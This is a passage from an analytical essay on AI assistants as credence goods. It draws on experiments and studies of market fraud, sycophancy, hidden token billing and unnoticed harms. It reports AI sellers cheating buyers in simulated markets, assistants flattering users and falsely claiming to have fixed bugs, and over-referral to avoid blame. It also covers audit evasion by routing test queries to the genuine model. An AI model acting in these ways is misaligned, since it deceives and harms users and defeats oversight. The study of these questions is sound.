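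One of their versions, in which buyers could both recognise and choose sellers, supports this explanation. In theory, these markets could achieve almost the full gains from trade, even with no rules and a known end, because buyers would reward sellers who had treated them well by returning to them, which cost the buyers nothing. In practice, the markets achieved 14% of the possible gains.

Removing the last round should still reduce undertreatment. At prices of 6 and 8, an honest seller earns an average of 3 per visit, 1.4 more than he gets without a customer. If he values each visit at 0.9 times the one before, a buyer's future business is worth 9 × 1.4 = 12.6 to him. Undertreating a large problem gains him 4 today, but she is certain to notice, so he does better to treat her properly if she would otherwise leave for good. Overcharging a buyer with a small problem gains him only 2, but she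 never notices, so he has no reason to stop even if the relationship never ends.

Public reviews may reveal a fraud that no buyer could detect from memory alone, because they let buyers compare their bills. If an honest seller charges half of his customers the major price, the chance that ten customers who compare bills all paid it is 1 in 1,024.

This reasoning only works if customers know how many large problems to expect. In the laboratory everyone knows that half the problems are large, but nobody knows what share of coding tasks needs a rewrite of several files, and that share differs between users. Occasional overcharging is also much harder to detect. If the seller overcharges only one in five buyers with small problems, 60% of his customers pay the major price instead of 50%, and it takes at least a hundred bills to distinguish that excess from chance.

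Field studies find the same problem in real markets. *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets* (Schniter, Tracy and Zíka, 2021) summarises two experiments by Henry Schneider in which car mechanics both overtreated and undertreated, and a hint of repeat business did not significantly improve their recommendations. In Athens, taxi drivers took longer and more expensive routes with passengers who seemed to come from elsewhere. In medicine, Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This gap is consistent with knowledgeable buyers being harder to overtreat, though doctors may also differ from other patients in ways unrelated to fraud.

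*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports that in a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, online ratings improved outcomes in a repair market, but letting customers diagnose the fault themselves did not. This is the best evidence here that an assistant's public reputation could matter more than Dulleck and colleagues' results suggest.

### Ratings when honest sellers can fail

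In the standard model, an honest seller never fails, so an unsolved problem proves that the seller cheated. But doctors, mechanics and AI assistants sometimes fail even when they are honest. Schniter and colleagues ran an online experiment with 297 sellers and 324 buyers to test what happens to ratings when honest sellers can fail.

Each seller advised buyers for three rounds on whether to buy an expensive service or use a cheap do-it-yourself one. The expensive service paid the seller more but was in the interest of only half the buyers. In some versions of the experiment, buyers rated the seller as satisfied, neutral or unsatisfied, and the next buyer saw the latest rating. In one set of versions, the seller's diagnosis was right 75% of the time. In another, the diagnosis was always right, but whichever service the buyer chose failed a third of the time by chance. In the rest, nothing was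 uncertain, and a buyer could tell from her payoff if she had been talked into the expensive service.

Between 12% and 20% of sellers recommended the expensive service to buyers who did not need it when there were no ratings, compared with 6% to 8% when there were. The difference is barely significant when all versions are pooled, and not significant in any single version. Sellers had to commit to their advice before the first round, so they were responding to the prospect of ratings rather than to ratings they had received. Ratings did not significantly raise what buyers earned.

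The reason may lie in what buyers rated. When nothing was uncertain, the probability of an "unsatisfied" rating was 71 percentage points higher after dishonest advice than after honest advice. When the diagnosis could be wrong, many buyers gave the seller the benefit of the doubt, and those who had paid for a service they did not need most often said that they were satisfied. When the service could fail, buyers blamed the seller for failures that were due to chance alone, and a failure raised the probability of an "unsatisfied" rating by 27 points.

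Later buyers still paid attention to these ratings. Across the versions with ratings, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to consult a seller with a "satisfied" rating than one with an "unsatisfied" rating. Honest sellers who had been unlucky therefore lost customers, while some who had sold an unnecessary service kept a good reputation. In terms of the deterrence condition, uncertainty narrowed the gap between the penalties for dishonesty and for honest failure.

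Sellers did not exploit the uncertainty, though the researchers had expected them to. Schniter and colleagues even state in their abstract that uncertainty makes sellers more honest, but the differences are not statistically significant, and sellers with ratings were slightly more dishonest under uncertainty. The safer reading is that uncertainty made the ratings less reliable without visibly changing sellers' honesty over three rounds. An AI developer has far more time to learn what users fail to punish, and can measure it directly in A/B tests.

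### AI agents as buyers and sellers

Two recent studies replace some or all of the participants with language models. Erlei used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, in markets that lasted a single round, so reputation played no part. When AI agents played both buyer and seller with no rules or liability, no buyer in any simulation approached a seller. Markets with only human participants did much better, because buyers were more trusting and many sellers were more honest than their self-interest required.

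Markets generally became less efficient when people bought from AI sellers. The AI sellers still earned considerably more than human sellers, at the buyers' expense, which gives businesses a reason to use them even where customers lose. Human buyers were also warier of AI sellers unless liability protected the buyers. The exception was a version in which buyers could verify the treatment and the AI had data from earlier games between people. In that version, the AI set attractive prices, drew in more buyers and then undertreated them on a large scale.

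Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI agent and choose its goal. Many chose to maximise the joint payoff of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the chosen goal, these agents took business away from selfish ones, and the markets worked very well even without rules. The improvement disappeared when buyers could not see the goal. Instructions to an AI agent can therefore commit a seller to considering the buyer's interests in a way that a human seller's promise cannot, but only if buyers can reliably check those instructions.

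Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, extended the game to 16 rounds with GPT-5.1 agents in both roles. Four sellers competed for four buyers, with 15 simulated markets for each version. In some versions, buyers could recognise sellers and remember how each had treated them. Sellers without a customer earned nothing, unlike those in Dulleck and colleagues' game. Even a sale at a price of 3 was therefore worth making, so in theory the market no longer collapsed.

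The AI sellers started with high prices and cut them quickly. When sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, almost all buyers were trading from the fourth round on. These sellers intended to undertreat nearly every buyer with a large problem, whether or not buyers could recognise them. Sellers without a stated goal intended to do so in 99.8% of cases when they were anonymous and 87% when buyers could recognise them. Human sellers in the corresponding markets undertreated 73% and 64% of the time. Reputation therefore lowered the rate modestly for both the human sellers and the AI sellers without a stated goal, but the AI sellers' rate was much higher to begin with.

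The AI buyers did little to punish this behaviour. They entered the market when prices were low enough and paid little attention to the incentives those prices gave the seller. Most chose the same cheap seller. Where sellers were selfish and recognisable, the four buyers together earned 55 over 16 rounds, compared with the 102 they could have earned by never trading. Verifiability brought no consistent improvement either, even though these sellers had no human resentments to act on.

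The sellers' instructions mattered far more than reputation. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to care only about fairness, or only about the joint payoff, undertreatment in the markets without rules fell to between 2% and 6%. Those told to care about fairness often overtreated instead, presumably because the unnecessary treatment made the two sides' earnings more equal.

The treatment choices are safer evidence than the incomes, some of which are hard to reconcile with those choices. If sellers undertreat every buyer with a large problem, and half of the problems are large, a market can earn about 12 per round on average. But Erlei and Meub report roughly 15 for selfish, anonymous sellers who almost always undertreated.

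GPT-5.1's 87% cheating rate comes from an abstract game in which the agents played "Player A" and "Player B" and were instructed to find a strategy. No user asked them for help, so the rate does not measure how often the model cheats its users. The simulations are more informative about buyers. People may come to use AI agents to choose and supervise other AI services, hoping the agents will be more vigilant than they are, but the buyer agents in these simulations had perfect records of past rounds and still kept returning to sellers who cheated them.

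### Paying for tokens and models that the user cannot see

Companies that sell programmers access to a language model usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer may have to pay for these tokens even if she sees only a summary of them. The price then depends on how much work the model did, which only the seller knows. Such pricing fits the credence-good model better than a flat subscription does.

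Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens. A customer receives an answer of 500 tokens, and her bill lists another 8,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. She pays 8.5 cents, of which 8 cents are for text she has never seen. Several things could be wrong with this bill:

- The model may have written only 6,000 tokens of reasoning. The company has then overcharged her by 2 cents, or 31% of the correct price.
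- The model may have written all 8,000 when 2,000 would have been enough. The bill is accurate, but 6 cents of it paid for overtreatment.
- The company may have passed her question to a smaller, cheaper model than the one she chose. This is overcharging if the answer is good enough, and undertreatment as well if it is not.

The buyer may receive an equally convincing answer in each case. If it solves her problem, she has no reason to complain, and her thumbs-up is not evidence that the bill was fair.

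Even when customers can see the text, they cannot be sure how many tokens the model produced. The word "discount" might be one token or two, "dis" and "count". Both look the same on the screen, but the second costs twice as much. A customer who has the program that divides text into tokens can count how many the text would usually take. But models occasionally produce an unusual division, so a higher number on the bill does not prove that anyone inflated it. If providers charged by the character, customers could check the bill for visible text themselves, but not for reasoning they cannot see.

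The identity of the model is a credence good of the second kind, like low-emission electricity, because the customer knows what she ordered but can't tell whether she received it. A company might save computing costs by secretly running a smaller model, or a compressed version of the one she ordered. Openly choosing a model for each question, as some products do, is not fraud.

If the model's files are public, an auditor can check this by running a genuine copy and comparing many answers statistically. She picks a question whose answer varies, such as a request for a number between 1 and 10, and puts it repeatedly to her own copy and to the company's service, with the same settings. She then compares how often each answer appears.

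Suppose her copy returns "7" in 60 of 100 trials and the service returns it in 40 of 100. To test whether this could be chance, she mixes all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and counts how many more 7s one group has than the other. She repeats this thousands of times. Fewer than one in a hundred of these splits will give a difference of 20 or more, so she has good evidence that the service is not running the same model in the same way. The same percentages from only 20 trials on each side would be weak evidence. In practice she would use many questions and compare whole answers, but the reasoning is the same.

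This is the statistical version of customers comparing their bills. An auditor who knows what answers the genuine product would give can detect the substitution from a large collection of answers, though not from any single one. One competent auditor can also run this check for thousands of customers who would never do it themselves.

The method has serious limits. If the company substitutes the cheaper model for only one request in ten, the expected difference in the example shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, and the auditor needs about a hundred times as many trials, or 10,000 on each side. A company that recognises the auditor's questions can send them to the genuine model and everyone else's to the cheap one. A difference may also have an innocent cause, such as different hardware or hidden instructions that the company adds to every request.

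When a model's weights are not public, as with those behind ChatGPT and Claude, an outside auditor has no genuine copy to compare with. She can compare the service's results this month with last month's, but if they differ, she knows only that something changed. Even when she can establish which model answered, she still does not know whether the customer needed that model, or whether 8,000 tokens of reasoning were more than the question required.

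## When an assistant gains trust by confirming what users believe

Most users, unlike an auditor with a genuine copy of the model, can compare a service's answers only with their own opinions. If a tenant asks an assistant whether his landlord may raise the rent and never learns the truth, he can check only whether the answer fits what he already thought. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) show in *Media Bias and Reputation* that judging a source this way is reasonable, and that it rewards sources for telling people what they already believe. They study the news media, but their argument applies to any source that has an incentive to look accurate to people who cannot check it.

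### How agreement becomes evidence of quality

Suppose the tenant is 80% sure that the rent increase is illegal. He has never used the assistant before, and he thinks it is equally likely to be a strong one, which is always right, or a weak one, which is right 60% of the time. For now, both kinds honestly report what they find.

A strong assistant agrees with him whenever he is right, so the chance of agreement is 80%. A weak one agrees if he is right and it gets the answer right (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48), or if he is wrong and it makes the same mistake (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08), which adds up to 56%. Agreement is therefore more typical of a strong assistant. After hearing it, he should believe that the assistant is strong with probability

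0.8 / (0.8 + 0.56) ≈ 59%.

If the assistant contradicts him, the probability falls from 50% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.44) ≈ 31%.

The tenant's confidence in his claim about the rent falls from 80% to 50% when the assistant contradicts him, so he isn't being vain or stubborn. But he also thinks less of the assistant, because a surprising answer is more often a mistake.

The picture changes if he later learns the truth, for instance from a tribunal:

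| The assistant's answer | He never finds out | He turns out to be right | He turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with him | 59% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Contradicted him | 31% | 0% | 62.5% |

Each figure is the probability he should then give to the assistant being strong. If he was wrong, that probability is 62.5% for the assistant that contradicted him and zero for the one that agreed, because a strong assistant never makes mistakes. Real assistants all make mistakes, so a user would judge them less harshly, but later checking would still reverse the ranking.

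As long as he never finds out, the developer of a weak assistant gains by making it agree more often. In 100 conversations like this one, a strong assistant contradicts the user 20 times and an honest weak one 44 times. If the weak assistant turns 24 of its 44 contradictions into agreement, users can no longer tell the two apart. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, this is how often a weak source agrees when nobody ever learns the truth. It does not agree every time, because then only strong sources would ever contradict anyone, and users would take a contradiction as proof of quality. (The model assumes that even a weak source is more accurate than the consumer's own guess, which is not so in this example, but the calculation does not depend on that.)

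Consumers in the model know that weak sources slant their reports, so agreement no longer raises their opinion of a source, and they get less accurate information than before. This happens even though they want only the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that if high-quality sources are rare and the slant does not vanish, a rule forcing the source to report honestly would leave it better off and consumers no worse off. Real users may not recognise the slant, in which case agreement continues to win their trust.

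### How much checking it takes

The same numbers show how often users would have to learn the truth for honesty to benefit the developer. Suppose a weak assistant's analysis suggests that the tenant is wrong and is 60% likely to be correct, and that the developer's future business is proportional to the user's belief that the assistant is strong. Agreeing with the tenant earns 28 points more trust than contradicting him if he never learns the truth, but contradicting him earns 12.5 points more on average if he does. Honesty therefore brings the developer more business only if the tenant learns the truth in more than 69% of cases.

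An assistant that is certain the user is wrong has more to gain from saying so, because contradicting him will earn 62.5 points if he finds out he was wrong. Even then, honesty scores better only if he finds out more than 31% of the time. These thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but Gentzkow and Shapiro derive the general pattern, in which a source reports honestly when the probability of checking is above some threshold and slants its reports more as the probability falls further below it.

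They find some support for this in the news. Weather forecasts show little bias, and local sports columnists do not favour the home team excessively in their predictions, presumably because readers know the score the next day. The model predicts more slant in coverage of a foreign war or the effects of a tax. By the same reasoning, an assistant has little to gain from telling a programmer that her code will run when it won't, and more to gain from approving a diet, a business plan or someone's reading of a contract.

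The inference can also lead users to trust an assistant more when it overclaims about its work. Suppose the shop owner thinks that a strong assistant can fix nine in ten bugs like hers and a weak one six in ten. If the assistant honestly reports that it could not fix the bug, the odds that it is weak quadruple, since a weak assistant would fail in 40% of cases and a strong one in 10%. If it falsely reports that it fixed the bug, as she expected it to, her opinion of it rises until she checks the price.

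Competition should help, because a rival can expose a slanted report. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, rival outlets learn the truth after the first report and tell their readers, which reduces the slant, whereas adding outlets under the same owner may change nothing. A user can ask a second assistant the same question in a minute, but this only helps if that assistant knows better and does not tailor its answer to the opinion the user reveals in the question.

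A newspaper also has to choose one slant for all its readers. After September 11, CNN showed an American flag on its domestic channel and quickly dropped it from its international broadcasts, but it needed two channels to do so. In an extension of the model, outlets divide the market and each slants its reports towards one group of readers. A single assistant can slant its answers for each user separately, and since nobody else sees the conversation, users on opposite sides of a dispute may never discover that it agreed with both.

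Survey and experimental results fit the theory but do not prove it. Nearly 30% of American conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reports, compared with fewer than 15% of liberals. In a psychology experiment, people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing when the results supported their own views. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that such results are equally consistent with people liking to have their beliefs confirmed. The difference matters because a user who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy will drop an assistant on learning that it was wrong, while one who enjoys agreement for its own sake may stay.

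Customers can also reward a welcome verdict that is unrelated to their beliefs. In California, cars must pass an emissions inspection carried out by private garages. *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market* reports that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage where they had passed than to one where they had failed. This is evidence of actual behaviour, not just stated intentions. However, drivers need the certificate whether or not their exhaust is clean, so they have a stronger motive to seek a favourable verdict than most people who ask an assistant for advice.

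### When honest advice looks like dishonest advice

Concern for reputation can also make an expert avoid a correct recommendation because dishonest experts make the same one. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct an example in which this concern destroys all the value of the expert's service. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) restate the example and work out when the result holds.

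In the example, each car brought to a mechanic is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only he can tell which. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the driver, the wrong one is worth -2, and staying away is worth 0. The mechanic is honest and wants what his customers want, but drivers think there is a 10% chance that he is a crook who replaces every engine. Each driver comes once and can see which repairs he did before, but not whether the cars needed them.

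An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines and a crook replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that a mechanic is a crook. The probability rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%. Drivers stay away once it passes 67%, so a mechanic loses his customers after five replacements in a row. A single tune-up proves that he is honest, because a crook never does one.

After four replacements in a row, then, an honest mechanic has a strong reason to give the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine. The driver can foresee this, so she expects a crook to replace her engine and an honest mechanic to give her a tune-up, whatever her car needs. Either way she loses 0.5 on average, so she stays away. The fourth replacement is therefore enough to drive customers away, which tempts him to give a needless tune-up after the third, and the same reasoning continues back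 to the first customer. A patient, honest mechanic earns almost nothing in the long run, although he would have kept every customer if nobody had suspected him.

AI assistants face a similar problem when the right answer is "I could not do this" or "you need a lawyer". An assistant that gives up too easily, or refers people to professionals mainly to protect its developer from blame, gives these answers all the time, so a user who gets three in a row may reasonably conclude that the assistant is useless, even if all three were correct. A version that answers the legal question anyway, or claims to have fixed a bug it couldn't fix, avoids this suspicion and may do better in A/B tests.

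An honest answer looks suspicious when it matches what dishonest advisers are known for saying. Ely and colleagues mention stockbrokers, some of whom always say that times are good. An honest broker may then say that times are bad when they are good, to avoid looking like one of them. If users come to see AI assistants as flatterers, an assistant could likewise gain credibility by criticising good work. This would distort its answers in the opposite direction from the distortion in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, and would be just as unhelpful to the user.

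Some experimental evidence supports the idea that experts give bad advice to protect their reputation. Soraperra and Suvorov, in *Doing Bad to Look Good*, tested whether people would act badly to avoid seeming greedy. Participants cared about their image but did not behave worse for its sake alone. Some did when a good image could raise their earnings in later interactions. A developer that depends on returning customers is in a position more like that of participants who could gain from a good image later.

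Ely and colleagues show that the extreme result in the mechanic example depends on several conditions. Customers must be free to stay away, because a mechanic without customers has no chance to show he is honest. They must also think it sufficiently unlikely that he is a mechanic who always does the right repair, whatever the consequences for him. If they think this likely enough, they come despite their suspicion, and an honest mechanic can dispel it with a single unnecessary tune-up.

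The result also fails if customers can see what the mechanic would do with each kind of car. Public tests on tasks with known answers, including some that no assistant can do, would give users similar information. A gift to customers also prevents the result if it is large enough to attract them even when the repair may be wrong, but small gifts make no difference. A developer might similarly refund users whenever its assistant admits failure, but the refund would have to make up for their lost time as well as the fee.

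Ely and colleagues show that letting customers learn whether the car ran afterwards does not solve the mechanic's problem if his diagnosis can be wrong, however rarely. Both a correct engine replacement and a crook's replacement then sometimes leave the car working and sometimes leave it broken. Partial checking therefore helps less here than in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, where enough of it restores full honesty.

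For AI assistants, the most important condition is that each driver comes only once. Ely and Välimäki find that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A programmer who uses an assistant every day can tolerate several admissions of failure to find out whether they are justified, since she will benefit from knowing. A newcomer who tries it three times has much less reason to be patient. The argument therefore applies best to new users and to people who rely on reviews.

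Having drivers forget older repairs is not a good solution. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines a market where drivers can see only recent periods. The market still collapses when their memory is long, and it survives when their memory is short only because they learn too little to change their decisions. No length in between gives drivers useful information without tempting the mechanic to do the wrong repair.

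### Do users prefer an assistant that sides with them?

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating users beyond what the facts support. The most detailed evidence here on how users respond to it comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. An earlier version from 2025 included two of these experiments, with 1,604 participants.

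The researchers first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, endorse what users have done. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people had endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' average rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning 48 percentage points. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. Both model rates exclude responses that took no explicit position.

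The third set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts in which the community had found the poster at fault, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. With this selection, any mistake a model made counted as siding with the user, and a model choosing at random between the two verdicts would have scored 50%. The other two sets are therefore better evidence of a tendency to approve. All of these tests date from March to August 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

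The three experiments on people do not depend on these rates. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. In each conflict, the community had blamed the author, while GPT-4o had sided with the author. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. The first of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

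In the third experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and morally unacceptable for the other half.

Afterwards, participants rated themselves and the assistant, mostly on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows by how many points the reply that sided with the user changed each rating, compared with the reply that did not:

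| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

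In the live chats, participants whose assistant took their side believed 25% more strongly that they were right than those whose assistant disagreed, and were 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also rated the assistant's quality about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75% of those whose assistant had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose assistant had taken their side.

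Participants trusted the reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but neither that belief nor a machine-like tone significantly weakened the reply's effect on how they judged the conflict. In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues also report that participants called the sycophantic assistant "objective" and "fair" about as often as the non-sycophantic one. Many of these users took the flattery for honest advice, so they did not knowingly choose flattery.

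The result on intention to return is the most troubling for the argument that users keep assistants honest. Deterrence requires users to leave more readily after a dishonest answer than after an honest one. But participants were less inclined to return to the assistant that told them what most people thought of their behaviour. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy.

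The direction of the effect is more worrying than its size. If 0.61 points is a 13% increase, people who talked to the disapproving assistant must have rated their likelihood of returning at about 4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for the others. So the average participant was still more likely than not to return to an assistant that had been instructed to treat their conduct as morally unacceptable. No sensible developer would design an honest assistant this way, and a tactful assistant that saw both sides might lose less trust, or none. The experiments did not test this because they had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

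Participants also only said whether they would use the assistant again, and nobody recorded whether they did. People who say they would return may forget about it, and people annoyed by criticism may be grateful for it a week later. Each participant had a single session, so none had time to act on the advice, see a friendship suffer and revise their opinion. Three-month retention, the measure Turley favours, could in principle capture these changes of mind.

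All the conflicts were between people, and all the participants were based in the United States. For the live chats, the researchers chose ambiguous situations with fairly low stakes. Advice on such conflicts is close to a pure credence good, because no test shows who was right and the user hears mostly his own side. By Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning, agreement should earn the most trust in these cases. The same 13% may not hold for a coding assistant whose user runs the program the same day.

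The experiments also don't show whether participants trusted the agreeable assistant because they took agreement as a sign of accuracy or because they enjoyed it. Showing participants that the assistant had been wrong, and then offering them another conversation, would help separate these explanations. In this study, participants learned only after giving their ratings that the researchers had fixed the assistant's position in advance. In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, much as people stop trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. The public backlash against the April 2025 GPT-4o update suggests that this can happen when the flattery is obvious enough.

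## Shortfalls and harms that users do not notice

Users turned against GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 because it was hard to miss. Many other shortfalls are easy to miss, and a person can use an assistant for years without noticing them. They escape for at least five reasons, which differ in what would bring the shortfall to light:

| Why the user misses it | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
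| She lacks the skill to check | The assistant translates her letter into Japanese, which she cannot read, and makes it sound rude | Someone who reads Japanese |
| The result comes late | It approves a tax deduction that the tax office rejects two years later | Time |
| The comparison is with something that never happened | A task takes her two hours with the assistant and would have taken 100 minutes without it | Doing many similar tasks both ways and timing them |
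| The harm is spread thin | Every answer includes two paragraphs she did not ask for, which take half a minute to read | Adding up the minutes over a year |
| The harm falls on someone else | She sends a colleague 600 lines of generated code, and he spends the afternoon finding the faults | A complaint from the colleague |

One case can belong in several rows. The shop owner loses a dollar at a time and finds out a month later. When an assistant wrongly assures a user that a quarrel was not his fault, he may have no way to check, and part of the harm falls on the friend who never gets an apology.

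Waiting reliably reveals only results that appear late, and the user still has to connect them with the advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who followed advice on reducing salt and was hospitalised with bromism, a poisoning that develops as bromide builds up in the body. Such an unusual illness gives doctors a reason to ask what the patient has been eating. It is harder to connect a business's failure with an assistant's approval of its plan two years earlier, because the business could have failed for many other reasons.

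Regular users of an assistant learn to skip the extra paragraphs, and may learn which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. But the more they rely on the assistant, the fewer tasks they do without it, so they know less about how long those tasks would take them alone.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

The missing comparison is a serious problem for the argument that users keep assistants honest, because users come back for the benefit they believe they get. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the benefit users believed they got with the benefit measured in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years.

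The developers listed real tasks from these projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

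The developers' forecasts implied that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed it had taken 80 minutes, but the measured figure was 119. Forecasts from experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, at 61 and 62 minutes.

The developers themselves reported how long they had spent on each task, so they had seen all the numbers they needed and still got the direction of the effect wrong. They did each task only once, with or without AI, and had no record of how long it would have taken the other way.

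The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The setting was also unusual, because these developers knew their code very well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues stress that AI tools may save time elsewhere. The gap between belief and measurement is better supported. Even if AI had added only 2% to the time, a developer who believed it had saved 20% would be wrong by 22 percentage points.

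The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR calls these results "only very weak evidence" of how much faster developers have become, and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to take part, because the random draw could force them to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which put some people off.

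The second experiment does not show whether developers have become better at judging how much they gain from AI. Some report very large speedups, but METR warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable. One participant said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. That estimate may well be right, but a developer who never does such a task by hand again cannot check it.

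A company that judges its assistant by three-month retention will miss some of these harms. Three months is long enough for a wrong price to turn up in the accounts, but users never learn how long the work would have taken without the assistant. A developer who is 19% slower with the assistant but believes she is 20% faster will renew her subscription and sincerely give it a thumbs-up.

Some of the harm may also fall on the user's colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes records that the company Faros AI collected on the work of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers still showed gains, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per submitted change had all grown several times faster. These growth rates suggest that the person who enjoys the speed and the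 person who checks the result may rate the assistant very differently. They do not prove a net loss, because incidents can multiply from a low base and still be outweighed by the gains, and nobody assigned the tools at random.

### Students who practised well and learned less

School exams give students a measurement that most users of assistants never get. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes a field experiment on mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost, the experiment ran in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes.

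In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic the class had already covered, and the students then practised on set problems. Some classes used *GPT Base*, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used *GPT Tutor*, which ran on the same model but was instructed to protect learning by giving hints. The remaining classes practised without AI. All the students then took an exam on the topic without any aids.

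During practice, students with GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than those without AI, but their exam grades were 17% lower. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the assistant as a crutch, so they solved more problems but learned less from them.

The Hechinger Report adds that in surveys during the experiment, students did not think ChatGPT had reduced their learning. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, says that even high-achieving students were too optimistic about their learning. Their exam grades did not correct this belief, because students could not see the grades they would have earned after practising alone. Comparing grades with classmates would not have helped much either, because the whole class had used the same tool.

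GPT Tutor's safeguards removed nearly all of the harm. Students who used it had practice grades 127% higher than students without AI, but scored about the same on the exam. A student who judged her progress by her practice grades would therefore have overestimated it with either version.

Students who chose a tool by their practice grades would pick GPT Tutor, the less harmful of the two. So what users want does not always conflict with what is good for them. But a student who mainly wants to finish her homework may prefer the version that gives her the answers, and the experiment did not let students choose. According to FutureEd, the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* suggests something similar for mathematics homework, although it has not yet passed peer review.

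### Patients who cannot tell good advice from bad

People with no medical training often lack the skill to check a diagnosis. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of patients with symptoms. They asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

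The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher for people who were not assigned a model than for those who were. The two groups were about equally good at choosing the right level of care.

The problem arose partly because users left out symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many users failed to pick it out. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those users put in their final answers, which is only slightly better than choosing among the suggestions at random.

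The participants could not tell that they might have done better with a search engine, because they never tried the same case with one. Two people, who could not see each other's conversations, described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models date from 2024, but newer products also make serious errors about urgency. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overrated the urgency of 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home. Overrated urgency is harder for a patient to notice, because if a doctor finds nothing wrong, she will probably be relieved and may even think the assistant was wise to be careful.

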